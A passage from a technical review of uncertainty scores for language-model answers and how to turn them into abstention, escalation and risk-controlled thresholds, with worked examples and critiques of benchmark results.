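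1. Sample several answers and score the similarity of each pair, as for the average distance.
2. Turn the table of similarities into a kernel, a matrix with no negative eigenvalues, and scale it so that the entries on its diagonal sum to one.
3. Compute the von Neumann entropy, −Σ λ log λ, where the λ are the kernel's eigenvalues.

With all-or-nothing similarities, ten answers in clusters of 6, 3 and 1 give eigenvalues of 0.6, 0.3 and 0.1 and an entropy of 0.898, which is exactly the discrete semantic entropy. Graded similarities give values between the entropy for separate clusters and the entropy for merged ones. In the Zeus example, with six answers of "Olympia", three of "Greece" and one of "Corinth", a similarity of 0.5 between "Olympia" and "Greece" gives an entropy of 0.789. Merging those two clusters would give 0.325.

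A table of entailment scores can have negative eigenvalues, which a kernel cannot have, so the method usually treats the answers as nodes in a network and models how heat would spread through it. The kernel is proportional to exp(−tL), where L is the network's Laplacian and t controls how far the heat spreads.

There is little independent evidence on whether Kernel Language Entropy improves on simpler summaries of the same similarity table. Ou and colleagues list it in their survey but leave it out of their experiments, and Vashurin and colleagues don't test it either. Lin and colleagues found that the choice of similarity measure mattered more than the choice of summary, which suggests that any gain over the average distance would be small.

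### Combining confidence with agreement

Token probabilities and agreement between samples can fail on different questions, which is a reason to use both. CoCoA multiplies them:

CoCoA = −log P(answer) × average dissimilarity between the answer and the samples

Suppose one answer has a probability of 0.35, because there are many ways to phrase it, but an average dissimilarity of 0.1 to the samples. Its CoCoA score is the negative log probability times the dissimilarity, or 1.05 × 0.1 = 0.105. Another answer has a probability of 0.72 but an average dissimilarity of 0.4, so its score is 0.33 × 0.4 = 0.131. Sequence probability would withhold the first answer before the second, and CoCoA would do the opposite. If every sample means the same as the answer, the CoCoA score is close to zero even if the answer's wording is improbable.

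*How Do Uncertainty Estimators Align with Hallucination Occurrence in LLMs?* compared 46 scores, including CoCoA, on three older chat models (Mistral 7B and two versions of Llama 2). The four tasks were short factual questions, long articles, questions about things that don't exist, and answers that had to stick to supplied documents. CoCoA and CCP offered the best compromise between a high average AUROC and a steady rank across the 12 model-task pairs. Plain sequence probability had a similar or higher average, but its rank varied more. The three scores ordered answers similarly, with average rank correlations of at least 0.78, so CoCoA had limited room to improve on sequence probability, its main ingredient.

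BSDetector combines agreement between samples with the model's judgement of its own answer. In Ou and colleagues' experiments, its performance depended heavily on the model. When DeepSeek-V3 answered school mathematics problems without reasoning first, BSDetector had an AUROC of 0.81, compared with 0.69 for the number of clusters. When Llama 3.2 1B answered TriviaQA questions, BSDetector's AUROC was 0.45, which is below chance, compared with 0.81 for the average distance between answers. P(True) for Llama was close to chance, at 0.52, so the model's judgement of its own answers probably added more noise than information.

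### Predicting dispersion from a single answer

Semantic Entropy Probes try to get the benefit of sampling without sampling each time. Building one takes four steps:

1. For a set of training questions, sample several answers each and compute the semantic entropy.
2. Split the questions into high and low entropy.
3. Run the model once on each question and record its activations at a chosen token.
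4. Fit a linear classifier that predicts the high or low label from the activations.

Once trained, the probe needs only the activations from a single answer, so it adds almost no computation. Training it requires sampled answers but no correctness labels. The probe requires access to the model's internals, and one fitted to one model won't work on another.

Li, Fang and colleagues (2026), in *OpenHalDet*, tested such a probe on four models with 3 to 14 billion parameters. For Llama 3.1 8B, the probe's average AUROC on question answering was 0.810, compared with 0.625 for semantic entropy computed from five samples. A probe can somewhat outperform the scores it was trained to predict by averaging out their noise, but a gap this large suggests that the semantic entropy baseline was unusually weak. The same baseline had an AUROC of 0.509 on mathematics. For the other three models, the probe's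 AUROC on question answering was between 0.648 and 0.729.

A correctness probe, such as the well-known SAPLMA, is trained on right-or-wrong labels. It predicts directly whether an answer is true, so it could in principle detect an error that the model repeats in every sample.

### Question answering, translation and summaries

The benchmark by Vashurin and colleagues covers enough tasks to set the best simple score beside the best elaborate one. It uses up to 2,000 test inputs for most tasks. In the table below, the simple scores include every measure of token probability, agreement and spread described in earlier sections. HUQ combines a token-probability score with the input's distance from training examples. The values are prediction rejection ratios:

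| Task | Mistral, simple | Mistral, elaborate | Stable LM, simple | Stable LM, elaborate |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| CoQA | 0.35 (average distance) | 0.35 (SentenceSAR) | 0.37 (average distance) | 0.34 (SentenceSAR) |
| TriviaQA | 0.67 (average distance) | 0.67 (SAR) | 0.63 (average distance) | 0.61 (CCP) |
| MMLU | 0.47 (sequence probability) | 0.48 (CCP) | 0.52 (sequence probability) | 0.47 (CCP) |
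| School mathematics | 0.49 (entropy over wordings) | 0.53 (CCP) | 0.45 (mean token entropy) | 0.50 (HUQ) |
| French to English | 0.42 (mean token entropy) | 0.37 (HUQ) | 0.37 (mean token entropy) | 0.44 (SAR) |
| German to English | 0.51 (mean token entropy) | 0.49 (HUQ) | 0.50 (sequence probability) | 0.50 (SAR) |
| News summaries | 0.31 (number of clusters) | 0.28 (SAR) | 0.30 (average distance) | 0.20 (SAR) |

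A simple score leads in seven of the 14 comparisons, an elaborate one leads in four, and three are ties. Picking the best score of each kind after seeing the results makes both kinds look better, but the averages for fixed methods are similar. Over the four question-answering sets, sequence probability, SAR and CCP all averaged 0.48 with Mistral. With Stable LM, sequence probability and CCP averaged 0.43 and SAR averaged 0.41.

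On translation and summaries, sequence probability averaged 0.18 with Mistral and 0.12 with Stable LM, well below SAR's 0.26 with both. But the average distance did about as well as SAR, with 0.25 and 0.26, so most of the improvement came from sampling rather than from SAR's weights.

The results for summaries are the least reliable. The models' summaries scored only 0.03 and 0.07 out of 1 on AlignScore, the quality measure used for that row, so there were few good summaries for the methods to identify. The results also depended heavily on the choice of quality measure. One method treats a word as suspect if the model would have written it without reading the article. With Stable LM, that method's rejection ratio was 0.61 when quality was measured by word overlap and 0.04 when it was measured by AlignScore.

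Vashurin and colleagues recommend token probabilities for short outputs and sampling for long ones, citing results grouped by length:

| Output length in characters | Sequence probability | SAR | Average distance |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1–2 | 0.71 | 0.67 | 0.64 |
| 3–6 | 0.62 | 0.55 | 0.56 |
| 7–24 | 0.67 | 0.73 | 0.74 |
| 25–85 | 0.57 | 0.64 | 0.71 |
| 86–138 | 0.54 | 0.68 | 0.77 |
| 139–210 | 0.38 | 0.67 | 0.78 |
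| 211–1,000 | 0.26 | 0.52 | 0.63 |

The advice is reasonable, but the table probably exaggerates the benefit of sampling. With the same measure of quality, the average distance had a ratio of at most 0.31 on translation or summaries alone, but 0.78 when the tasks are mixed. The translations scored between 0.81 and 0.85 on AlignScore and the summaries close to zero. A score could therefore do very well on the mixture just by separating summaries from translations, which doesn't help identify bad translations.

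More elaborate prompts can also improve confidence estimates, and they need only the model's text output. Vashurin and colleagues tested several ways of asking GPT-4o mini for its confidence. On TriviaQA, asking in a separate turn rather than in the same reply raised the rejection ratio from 0.42 to 0.55, but the best sampling scores reached 0.60. On MMLU, asking for several guesses and then for a confidence in each reached 0.44, while no sampling score was above 0.32.

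### Models that reason before answering

Some methods try to use the reasoning itself. CoT-UQ takes information from the reasoning steps into account when it scores the answer, and Topo-UQ turns several explanations into graphs and measures how much the graphs differ. Ou and colleagues compared both with ordinary scores on Qwen3 1.7B, which they prompted to reason before it answered. The AUROC values were:

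| Score | TriviaQA | School mathematics |
|---|---|---|
| Number of clusters | 0.846 | 0.871 |
| Average distance | 0.844 | 0.884 |
| Sequence probability | 0.692 | 0.708 |
| BSDetector | 0.655 | 0.927 |
| Best of four CoT-UQ versions | 0.545 | 0.569 |
| Topo-UQ | 0.437 | 0.458 |

The methods designed for reasoning performed close to chance, while counting the distinct meanings among the sampled answers worked well. BSDetector did best on mathematics, but on TriviaQA it did worse than even sequence probability. These results come from one small model, and a larger one may write more informative reasoning.

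When the Qwen3 and Llama 3.2 models answered without reasoning, the average distance and the eigenvalue score ranked best overall among 16 methods. These included MARS, BSDetector and Semantic Density, which replaces clusters with graded similarities.

The study's result for eccentricity looks like a mistake. Lin and colleagues found that eccentricity worked about as well as the average distance, but here it had an AUROC of 0.193 on TriviaQA and 0.227 on mathematics when the model reasoned. A score that ranks answers backwards so reliably was probably entered with the wrong sign. Reversing the sign would give AUROCs of 0.807 and 0.773.

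### Whether the best score carries over to another task

*How Do Uncertainty Estimators Align with Hallucination Occurrence in LLMs?* used Kendall's τ to measure how much the ranking of the 46 scores changed between settings. τ is the share of pairs of scores that keep the same order minus the share that switch. When the model stayed the same and the task changed, τ averaged only 0.09 to 0.13, so about 55% of the pairs kept their order, compared with the 50% expected by chance.

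The rankings agreed better when the task stayed the same and the model changed. Here τ was 0.71 for long articles and 0.66 for short factual questions, but only 0.34 for faithfulness to documents and 0.30 for questions about things that don't exist. A benchmark that tests the same task on a different model is therefore a better guide than one that tests the same model on a different task.

The lowest-ranked methods varied less across the 12 combinations than the highest-ranked ones. Two density-based methods, which treat an answer as uncertain if its activations are unlike those of the training examples, each ranked among the five worst in 10 of the 12. A wrong answer comes from the same model as a right one, so it needn't have unusual activations. Access to a model's internals and a stage of training evidently aren't enough to make a method perform well.

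### Probes trained on similar questions

OpenHalDet gives the best evidence for trained methods. Li and colleagues used 17 datasets, covering question answering, summaries, mathematics, code and calls to software tools. GPT-4o mini labelled the answers. Each trained probe learned from 60% of a dataset, with the rest set aside for validation and testing. The best AUROC values for Qwen3 14B were:

| Task | Best simple score | Best elaborate score |
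|---|---|---|
| Question answering | 0.739 (P(True)) | 0.783 (MIND) |
| Answers from documents | 0.738 (perplexity) | 0.837 (MIND) |
| Summaries | 0.616 (P(True)) | 0.665 (PRISM) |
| Mathematics | 0.825 (length-normalised entropy) | 0.820 (Eigenscore) |
| Science problems | 0.709 (P(True)) | 0.806 (MIND) |
| Code | 0.678 (perplexity) | 0.694 (semantic entropy probe) |
| Tool calls | 0.799 (perplexity) | 0.880 (SAPLMA) |
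| Multilingual questions | 0.737 (perplexity) | 0.752 (MIND) |

MIND and PRISM are also probes that read the model's activations. Across all four models and eight kinds of task, an elaborate method had the highest AUROC in 26 of 32 cases, and in 24 of those it was a trained probe.

Choosing one method in advance is a fairer test. Averaging the eight kinds of task equally gives:

| Model | Perplexity | SAR | Semantic entropy probe | SAPLMA | MIND |
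|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Llama 3.1 8B | 0.713 | 0.681 | 0.756 | 0.764 | 0.746 |
| Llama 3.2 3B | 0.635 | 0.663 | 0.618 | 0.731 | 0.737 |
| Qwen3 8B | 0.644 | 0.638 | 0.609 | 0.731 | 0.747 |
| Qwen3 14B | 0.687 | 0.641 | 0.672 | 0.737 | 0.756 |

SAPLMA and MIND beat perplexity on every model, by 0.03 to 0.10. The benchmark's sentence-level version of SAR beat perplexity in only 15 of the 32 cases, although it needs five extra answers. Other probes did poorly. CCS and HaloScope, which look for a pattern of truthfulness in the activations without correctness labels, averaged 0.581 and 0.613 for Llama 3.1 8B.

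In the published values for Qwen3 8B, perplexity and length-normalised entropy have identical results on four of the eight kinds of task, which suggests a copying error. None of the more than 500 AUROC values is below 0.5, although many are close to it. Chance alone should have put a few lower, so the software may have reversed scores that ranked answers backwards. Such reversals would make the weak methods look better than they are, but could hardly explain the lead of the strong ones.

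A larger limitation is that the probes were trained and tested on questions from the same dataset. A probe may have learned which kinds of question in that dataset the model tends to get wrong, and this might not carry over to the new questions a deployed system faces. The simple scores also made no use of the labelled questions the probes were trained on. A small classifier trained on the same questions to combine perplexity, answer length and agreement would be a fairer baseline.

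### Small gains or consistent ones

The results for untrained methods support researchers who consider the gains small and dependent on the setting. Token weights made almost no difference, SAR matched the average distance on translation and summaries, and the ranking of scores hardly carried over from one task to another. Ielanskyi and colleagues' finding that a favourable choice of label can improve almost any method's results also supports this view.

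The opposing view is that combined and trained methods consistently beat simple ones where labels or model internals are available. Results for SAPLMA and MIND on four fairly recent models support this for trained methods, at least on familiar kinds of questions. The evidence for combined methods is weaker. CoCoA's rank was steadier than sequence probability's, but its average was no higher, and BSDetector's performance ranged from excellent to worse than chance.

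The two views mostly concern different methods. SAR and Kernel Language Entropy process the same probabilities and samples as the simple scores, so they add little new information. A correctness probe uses the model's activations and examples of its past mistakes. CCP falls between the two because it uses tokens that the model assigned probability to but didn't generate. Its gains were larger on biographies than on short answers.

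### What each gain costs

In the table below, gains given as a ratio are differences in prediction rejection ratio between each method and sequence probability, on Vashurin and colleagues' four question-answering sets and two models. BSDetector's AUROC gain is also over sequence probability, across Ou and colleagues' four small models and three tasks without reasoning. The probes' AUROC gain is over perplexity, using Li and colleagues' averages.

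| Method | Answers generated per question | Extra model | Labels | Access | Gain |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Average distance | several | entailment | none | text | −0.17 to +0.09 (ratio) |
| TokenSAR | 1 | similarity | none | token probabilities | −0.16 to +0.08 (ratio) |
| CCP | 1 | entailment | none | probabilities of alternative tokens | −0.07 to +0.07 (ratio) |
| SAR | several | similarity | none | token probabilities | −0.19 to +0.05 (ratio) |
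| Kernel Language Entropy | several | entailment | none | text | no comparable figure |
| CoCoA | 1 plus samples | similarity | none | token probabilities | steadier rank, no higher average |
| BSDetector | several, plus a self-assessment | entailment | none | text | −0.24 to +0.28 (AUROC) |
| Semantic entropy probe | 1 | probe | none, but samples for training | activations | −0.03 to +0.04 (AUROC) |
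| Correctness probe (SAPLMA) | 1 | probe | right or wrong | activations | +0.05 to +0.10 (AUROC) |

Li and colleagues also timed the methods on Llama 3.2 3B, counting the time to generate samples and train probes. Methods that sample repeatedly were consistently the slowest. The extra time helped less on question answering than on reasoning and code, where sampling was more competitive.

The extra work these methods require depends on what a system already does. If it samples several answers to show the most common one, computing the average distance adds only the comparisons between them. A correctness probe takes little compute to run, but its labels record one model's mistakes, so replacing the model means labelling new answers and retraining the probe. Customers of commercial models usually can't access the activations a probe needs.

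## Turning a score into a rule for answering or abstaining

If an operator can say how much worse a wrong answer is than no answer, they can use that to calculate the threshold for answering. Otherwise, they can set a maximum error rate and look for the loosest threshold that keeps to it.

### Setting the threshold by cost

Suppose a right answer gains 1 point, a wrong answer loses L points and abstaining scores 0. If an answer has a probability p of being right, showing it has an expected score of

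p − (1 − p) × L

which is above zero when

p > L / (1 + L)

With L = 3, the system should answer only if its probability of being right is above 0.75. This is equivalent to Chow's rule with an abstention penalty c of 0.25.

Abstaining usually has a downside too, such as taking up a person's time. If abstaining loses d points on balance, the system should answer when p > (L − d) / (1 + L). With L = 3, setting d = 0.5 lowers the threshold from 0.75 to 0.625.

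### Turning a score into a probability

The cost rule requires a probability, but most raw scores are not reliable probabilities. The simplest fix is to group the calibration questions by score and use the share of right answers in each group. Suppose there are 100 calibration questions for which eight of the ten samples agreed, and the model got 72 of them right. An agreement of 0.8 then maps to a probability of 0.72, and at L = 3 the system would abstain.

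This works well for scores with only a few possible values. For a continuous score, Platt scaling fits a smooth curve instead. Suppose the fitted curve for G-NLL is

probability of being right = 1 / (1 + e^−(2 − 3 × G-NLL))

The "Canberra" answer has a G-NLL of 0.33, which corresponds to a probability of 0.73, just below the 0.75 required for L = 3. A probability of 0.75 corresponds to a G-NLL of 0.30, so the G-NLL threshold is 0.30. If the operator later changes L to 2, the required probability drops to 0.67, and the operator can read the new threshold off the same curve without new labels.

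The same kind of regression can combine several scores. Phillips, Gustafsson and colleagues (2026) combined semantic entropy with a correctness probe in *Entropy Alone is Insufficient for Safe Selective Prediction in LLMs*. For Qwen3 4B on TriviaQA, the AUROC was 0.910 for the combination, 0.888 for the probe alone and 0.844 for semantic entropy alone. But for Ministral 8B, semantic entropy did better alone (0.823) than combined with the probe (0.796).

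A low calibration error doesn't ensure good decisions. Suppose a model is right 80% of the time and a method gives every answer a probability of 0.8. Its calibration error is zero, but at L = 3 the system answers every question and averages only 0.2 points. A second method gives half of the answers a probability of 0.90 and the other half 0.60, but they are right 95% and 65% of the time. Its calibration error is higher, at 0.05, but the system answers only the better half and averages 0.4 points.

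*Decision-Aligned Evaluation of Uncertainty Quantification* (Schneider, Rochussen and colleagues, 2026) proves that, for yes-or-no decisions like this one, no assumption about the penalties for wrong decisions guarantees that expected calibration error ranks methods by the value of their decisions. The Brier score, the average squared difference between the probability and the outcome, does so only if every threshold from 0 to 1 is equally likely. A team that knows its L can instead compare methods by their average points at that L.

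### Setting the threshold by target risk

A target risk is hard to guarantee because the error rate observed on the calibration set is only an estimate. Suppose a threshold lets through 200 calibration questions and 10 of the answers are wrong. The observed risk is 5%, but the true risk could easily be higher.

The Clopper-Pearson bound gives an upper limit. It is the error rate at which 10 or fewer errors in 200 answers would have a probability of only 5%:

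upper bound = BetaInv(1 − δ; errors + 1, answers − errors)

BetaInv gives quantiles of the beta distribution, and δ is the accepted chance that the bound is too low. For 10 errors in 200 answers and δ = 0.05, the upper bound on the error rate is about 8.3%. An operator can't be 95% confident that this threshold meets a 5% target, even though the observed error rate is exactly 5%.

A sample of 200 answers can confirm a 5% target at this confidence only if it contains at most 4 errors. Even with no errors, confirming the target takes at least 59 answers. Hoeffding's inequality gives a simpler but much looser bound, the observed error rate plus √(log(1/δ) / 2n) for n answers, which is 13.7% in the example.

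### Why trying many thresholds needs a correction

The 8.3% bound is valid for one threshold chosen in advance. A team that checks 20 thresholds and keeps the loosest one that passes has 20 chances to find one that passed by luck.

The simplest correction divides δ by the number of thresholds. With 20 thresholds, each bound uses δ = 0.0025, and the bound for 10 errors in 200 answers rises from 8.3% to about 11%. The correction is cautious because neighbouring thresholds accept mostly the same answers, so their measured error rates tend to be too high or too low together.

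Fixed-sequence testing tests each threshold at the full δ instead of dividing δ among them. It goes from strict to loose thresholds in an order fixed beforehand and stops at the first failure. An unsafe threshold can be selected only if the first unsafe one in the sequence passes, which happens with probability at most δ. The starting threshold must let through enough answers to have a chance of passing, or the procedure stops immediately.

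Dong and Shinnou (2026), in *Uncertainty-Aware Abstention in Large Language Models with Provable Alignment Guarantees*, tested these bounds with semantic entropy from ten samples. They split each question set in half at random 100 times, choosing the threshold on one half and testing it on the other. With the Clopper-Pearson bound and a 5% target, the results on TriviaQA included:

| Model | Error rate without abstaining | Splits with no valid threshold | Coverage | Error rate on answered questions |
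|---|---|---|---|---|
| Llama 3.1 8B | 11.5% | 0 | 71.6% | 4.2% |
| Qwen2.5 14B | 8.8% | 0 | 62.1% | 4.0% |
| Qwen2.5 3B | 16.3% | 34 | 23.8% | 3.8% |
| Vicuna 7B | 16.9% | 99 | 29.9% | 5.7% |

Coverage depends on how accurate the model is and how well the score ranks its answers. Qwen2.5 14B made fewer errors than Llama but could answer fewer questions at the same target. The choice of bound also mattered: Hoeffding's bound gave no valid threshold for Llama in 52 of the 100 splits.

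If few splits have a valid threshold, those splits are more likely to have had a lucky calibration set. On CommonsenseQA, a multiple-choice test, Vicuna 13B had a threshold in only 14 splits, and its average error rate in those was 5.5%, above the target. The guarantee allows for this to some extent because it covers the whole procedure, including splits where it finds no threshold.

The paper's experiments also differ from its proof. The proof divides δ by the number of thresholds, which are fixed in advance. For the experiments, Dong and Shinnou used the full δ and called the procedure fixed-sequence testing. But their published pseudocode checks every score in the calibration set and keeps the loosest one that passes, even after earlier failures. If the experiments followed this pseudocode, neither the proof's guarantee nor that of fixed-sequence testing applies to them.

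### Conformal abstention

Conformal methods use a calibration set to give guarantees that hold for any model and any score. Abbasi-Yadkori, Kuzborskij and colleagues (2024), in *Mitigating LLM Hallucinations via Conformal Abstention*, applied one to language models. Their rule picks the loosest threshold that satisfies

(wrong answers shown + 1) / (n + 1) ≤ target

where n is the number of calibration questions, including those the system declines. With 200 questions and a 5% target, the rule allows 9 wrong answers.

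The risk here is the share of all questions that the system answers wrongly, whereas selective risk is the share of answered questions that it gets wrong. If the system answers half of the questions, a 5% limit allows up to 10% of the answers users see to be wrong.

Counting all questions helps because loosening the threshold can only add wrong answers, so this risk, unlike selective risk, never falls as coverage rises. Abbasi-Yadkori and colleagues point out that an earlier method for controlling selective risk used binary search, which can miss a valid threshold or pick an invalid one when the risk goes up and down. Their own rule needs no correction for trying many thresholds.

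The guarantee is an average over possible calibration sets, so some sets produce a threshold whose error rate exceeds the target. An operator has only one calibration set and may prefer a guarantee that holds for, say, 95% of sets. The paper also tests confidence bounds that provide this, but they are stricter. With 200 questions and a 5% target, the Clopper-Pearson bound allows 4 wrong answers instead of 9.

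In the experiments, Gemini Pro answered each question once by greedy decoding and ten more times at a temperature of 0.9. The score was the number of samples that Gemini judged to match the greedy answer. On TriviaQA, using this count led to about as many abstentions as using the log-probability of the greedy answer. On Temporal Sequences, a reasoning test with many longer answers, the count led to fewer abstentions at the same risk.

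Conformal methods assume that the calibration questions and future questions are exchangeable, meaning that shuffling them together would make no statistical difference. The model, prompt and sampling settings must also stay the same. These methods don't require a good score, but a poor one makes the system abstain more often.

The guarantee covers the error rate measured with the labels, which may differ from the true error rate. Abbasi-Yadkori and colleagues checked 100 answers by hand for each question set. For Temporal Sequences, they set the labelling rule so that the measured error rate would be at most five percentage points too low on average, so a measured rate of 5% could mean a true rate of 10%. Dong and Shinnou counted a TriviaQA answer as right if its sentence similarity to the reference was high enough, without a comparable check.

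The guarantee is also an average over questions, so it does not protect users who ask about a rare topic with a high error rate. If 95% of a system's answers are on common topics with a 4% error rate, and the rest are on a rare topic with a 24% error rate, the overall error rate is 5%.

### Why equal AUROC can hide a difference

AUROC covers the whole ranking, but a strict target depends mostly on the answers the score treats as most certain. Suppose two scores rank the same eight answers, four of them right and four wrong:

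| Answers let through | Score A: latest answer | Score A: risk | Score B: latest answer | Score B: risk |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | wrong | 1 | right | 0 |
| 2 | right | 1/2 | right | 0 |
| 3 | right | 1/3 | wrong | 1/3 |
| 4 | right | 1/4 | wrong | 1/2 |
| 5 | right | 1/5 | right | 2/5 |
| 6 | wrong | 1/3 | right | 1/3 |
| 7 | wrong | 3/7 | wrong | 3/7 |
| 8 | wrong | 1/2 | wrong | 1/2 |

Each score ranks the right answer above the wrong one in 12 of the 16 right-wrong pairs, so both have an AUROC of 0.75. If at most 10% of the answers given can be wrong, the model can't answer any questions using score A but can answer two using score B. Raising the limit to 20% lets it answer five questions using score A, but still only two using score B.

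The excess area under the risk-coverage curve, or E-AURC, takes more account of errors among the most certain answers:

E-AURC = area for the score − area for a perfect ranking

The area is the average of the risk column. It is 0.443 for score A, 0.312 for score B and 0.183 for a perfect ranking. Subtracting the perfect ranking's area gives an E-AURC of 0.260 for A and 0.129 for B, where lower is better. An error at the top of the ranking increases the risk at every level of coverage, so it adds more to the area than a later error does.

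Target calibration error, or TCE, measures how close a system comes to the risk it was set up for. For each target, the operator tunes the threshold on the calibration set and measures the risk on separate test questions:

TCE = average of |risk on test questions − target|

If target risks of 5%, 10% and 20% lead to test risks of 12%, 13% and 21%, the TCE is 3.7 percentage points, the average of the absolute differences. A test risk below the target counts as much as one equally far above it.

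Phillips and colleagues found that, for Gemma 3 4B on TriviaQA, semantic entropy and the correctness probe both had an AUROC of 0.752 and had similar E-AURC values (0.170 and 0.161). But over targets from 5% to 30%, the TCE was 0.215 for semantic entropy and 0.074 for the probe. Such gaps can arise when a model repeats the same wrong answer in every sample, because no entropy threshold can exclude that answer.

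The difference may partly be noise. The calibration and test sets had only 150 questions each, and the TCE for semantic entropy had a standard deviation of 0.149 when the researchers resampled the questions. If no threshold lets any answers through, Phillips and colleagues use the model's overall error rate as the test risk, although a system that answers nothing makes no errors. On a set of hard medical questions, six of the seven scores for Gemma had a TCE of 0.657, probably for this reason. Coverage should therefore be reported alongside TCE.

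### Answering only when every sample agrees

The simplest threshold for sampled answers is complete agreement. *When Models Hesitate* (Arana, Carandang and colleagues, 2026) tested this with a score called answer instability, the entropy of a model's final answers across five samples. GPT-4o, GPT-4o mini, Claude Sonnet 4.5 and Claude Haiku 4.5 each received 50 school mathematics problems, 50 MMLU questions and 30 instructions with a checkable rule, such as writing a sentence without digits. The most common of the five answers counted as the model's answer.

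All five samples agreed in 421 of the 520 cases, and 9.5% of those answers were wrong. In the other 99 cases, 61.6% of the answers were wrong. Abstaining on any disagreement therefore reduced the error rate from 19.4% to 9.5% while keeping 81% of the answers. In the remaining 40 errors, the model gave the same wrong answer five times.

With five samples, the lowest possible entropy above zero is just over 0.5, which occurs when four samples agree and one differs. Every threshold up to 0.5 therefore gives the same results, so the paper's report of identical results in that range doesn't support its conclusion that the threshold needs no careful tuning. Raising the threshold to 0.6 accepts answers with a four-to-one majority, which increases coverage to 94.2% and lowers accuracy to 84.2%. These figures imply that more than half of the four-to-one answers were wrong.

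The checkable instructions make the score look better than it is, because agreement between samples was measured on whether each output followed the rule, which is also the correctness label. The AUROC was 0.963 on these instructions, 0.680 on mathematics and 0.656 on MMLU. The mathematics and MMLU values are a better guide to how the score would work on ordinary questions.

### What to do after abstaining

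A system that withholds an answer can say "I don't know", ask the user a question, look for documents, try again, or pass the question to a stronger model or a person. The best choice depends on why the answer was doubtful.

Saying "I don't know" takes no further work, but the user loses a correct answer if the withheld one was right. In *Hallucination as output-boundary misclassification* (2026), GPT-4o and GPT-4o mini gave no unsupported answers when told to abstain if they lacked enough evidence, but they also declined 10% of the questions they could have answered. A less specific answer is sometimes a good compromise. In *Why Language Models Hallucinate* (2025), Kalai, Nachum and colleagues give the example of answering "Sometime in autumn" instead of guessing an exact date.

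Asking the user helps if the question is ambiguous, and retrieving documents helps if the model lacks a fact. Trying again with more reasoning may help with mathematics. Arana and colleagues asked the models to reason step by step whenever the five samples disagreed, which raised accuracy from 80.6% to 92.3%. They reported that doing this for every question gave 100% accuracy and used 29% more tokens. The perfect score is hard to believe because the same models had answered only 60% to 82% of the MMLU questions correctly, so the gain from trying again is also uncertain.

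Passing a question to a stronger model is worthwhile if that model is likely enough to be right. If its probability of being right is q, the expected score is

q − (1 − q) × L − cost of escalating

With L = 3 and a 0.2-point deduction for escalating, the expected score is 0.4 if q is 0.9, but −0.4 if q is 0.7. In the second case, "I don't know" is the better response, however unsure the first model was. The stronger model's answers therefore need their own threshold. The same formula applies to escalating to a person, with a larger deduction and often a higher q.

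### Predicting an error is different from predicting that escalation will help

Pishehvar, Morandi and Viswanathan (2026), in *Evaluating Escalation Signals for LLM Routing*, tested whether semantic entropy from a small model shows when to use a larger one. Gemma 3 1B and Gemma 3 12B answered 250 school mathematics problems. The small model's answer was the most common of ten samples. The paper's accuracy figures imply these four outcomes:

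| | Large model right | Large model wrong |
|---|---|---|
| Small model right | 28.4% | 8.8% |
| Small model wrong | 20.0% | 42.8% |

The small model was wrong on 62.8% of the problems, but the large model could correct only about a third of those errors. Semantic entropy predicted the small model's errors with an AUROC of 0.871, but predicted the cases where escalation would help (the 20.0% in the table) with an AUROC of only 0.734. The small model can be equally inconsistent on a problem the large model can solve and on one that neither can, and its samples contain no direct evidence to distinguish the two.

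The score was still useful for routing. Sending the 56% of problems with the highest entropy to the large model gave an accuracy of 52.8%, compared with 43.5% for sending the same number at random and 48.4% for always using the large model. Routing can beat the large model because the small one is sometimes right when the large one is wrong. Both models' accuracies are low for school mathematics, perhaps because the test cut answers off at 256 tokens, so the proportions may differ in other systems.

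Sampling can cost more than it saves. If the large model costs γ times as much per answer as the small one, and the system takes k samples and escalates a share r of the questions, routing is cheaper than always using the large model only if

γ > k / (1 − r)

With ten samples and 56% of questions escalated, routing would break even only if the large model used about 23 times as much compute per answer as the small one. Judging by parameter counts, it uses 12 times as much, so routing would take 39% more compute than always using the large model. Five samples predicted errors about as well as ten, with an AUROC of 0.865, and made routing more accurate than the large model with slightly less compute.

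Pishehvar and colleagues also recommend two checks before building a router. The first is whether the score predicts errors better than a simple measure of the question's apparent difficulty. On artificial arithmetic problems, semantic entropy predicted errors with AUROCs of 0.830 and 0.867 in two runs, while multiplying the number of digits by the number of operations gave 0.839 and 0.830. The second is how much a perfect router could gain. On the same problems, a perfect router would have been only 2.1 percentage points more accurate than the large model.

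In a small preliminary test on PopQA, which covers many obscure subjects, both models were wrong on 72% of the questions. Escalation couldn't help with these because both models lacked the facts. The researchers concluded that such questions need retrieval and dropped PopQA from the study.

### Benchmarks that reward guessing

Developers may have little incentive to make models abstain. Kalai and colleagues argue that this is because most benchmarks give one point for a right answer and none for a wrong answer or "I don't know". A guess has some chance of being right, so abstaining is never the best strategy.

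Suppose one model answers 70 of 100 questions, gets 66 of them right and abstains on the other 30. A second model gives the same 70 answers but guesses on those 30 and gets 6 right. The second model has higher accuracy, 72% to 66%, but it gives 28 wrong answers instead of 4. If a right answer earns one point, a wrong answer loses three and an abstention scores zero, the first model scores 54 and the second −12.

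Of the ten popular benchmarks that Kalai and colleagues examined, nine gave no credit for abstaining, including GPQA, MMLU-Pro, Humanity's Last Exam and the software bug-fixing test SWE-bench. The exception was WildBench, where a judge model grades answers on a scale, but "I don't know" might still score lower than a fair answer containing false claims.

Kalai and colleagues propose keeping these benchmarks but stating a confidence target t in each question, with a penalty of t / (1 − t) for a wrong answer, which is the cost rule solved for the penalty. A target of 0.75 gives a penalty of 3 (the paper mistakenly prints 2), and 0.9 gives 9. Because the prompt states the target, one model can in principle do best at every target by adjusting how often it abstains, but current models do this poorly when told the penalty.

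*Evaluating large language models for accuracy incentivizes hallucinations* (Kalai, Nachum and colleagues, 2026, *Nature*) presents a later version of the argument. Its experiment ran four frontier models on all 4,326 SimpleQA questions with different instructions about abstaining, according to the notes published with the code (*Reproducing the experiments for the paper*).

Some newer benchmarks do measure abstention. AA-Omniscience, a knowledge test from the company Artificial Analysis, reports a hallucination rate alongside accuracy. According to the blog Live in the Future, GPT-5.5 had the highest accuracy recorded on the test when it came out in April 2026, at 57%, but its hallucination rate was nearly 90%. These figures are compatible only if the hallucination rate is the share of wrong answers among the questions the model did not answer correctly. On that reading, GPT-5.5 answered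 about 38% of all questions wrongly and abstained on about 5%, so roughly 40% of its answers were wrong.

A hallucination rate of this kind measures how often a model guesses when it doesn't know the answer, rather than how often users see errors. A model that answers 95% of questions correctly and guesses wrong on the rest would have a rate of 100%, although only 5% of its answers would be wrong. Selective risk and coverage together would be more useful to someone choosing a model.

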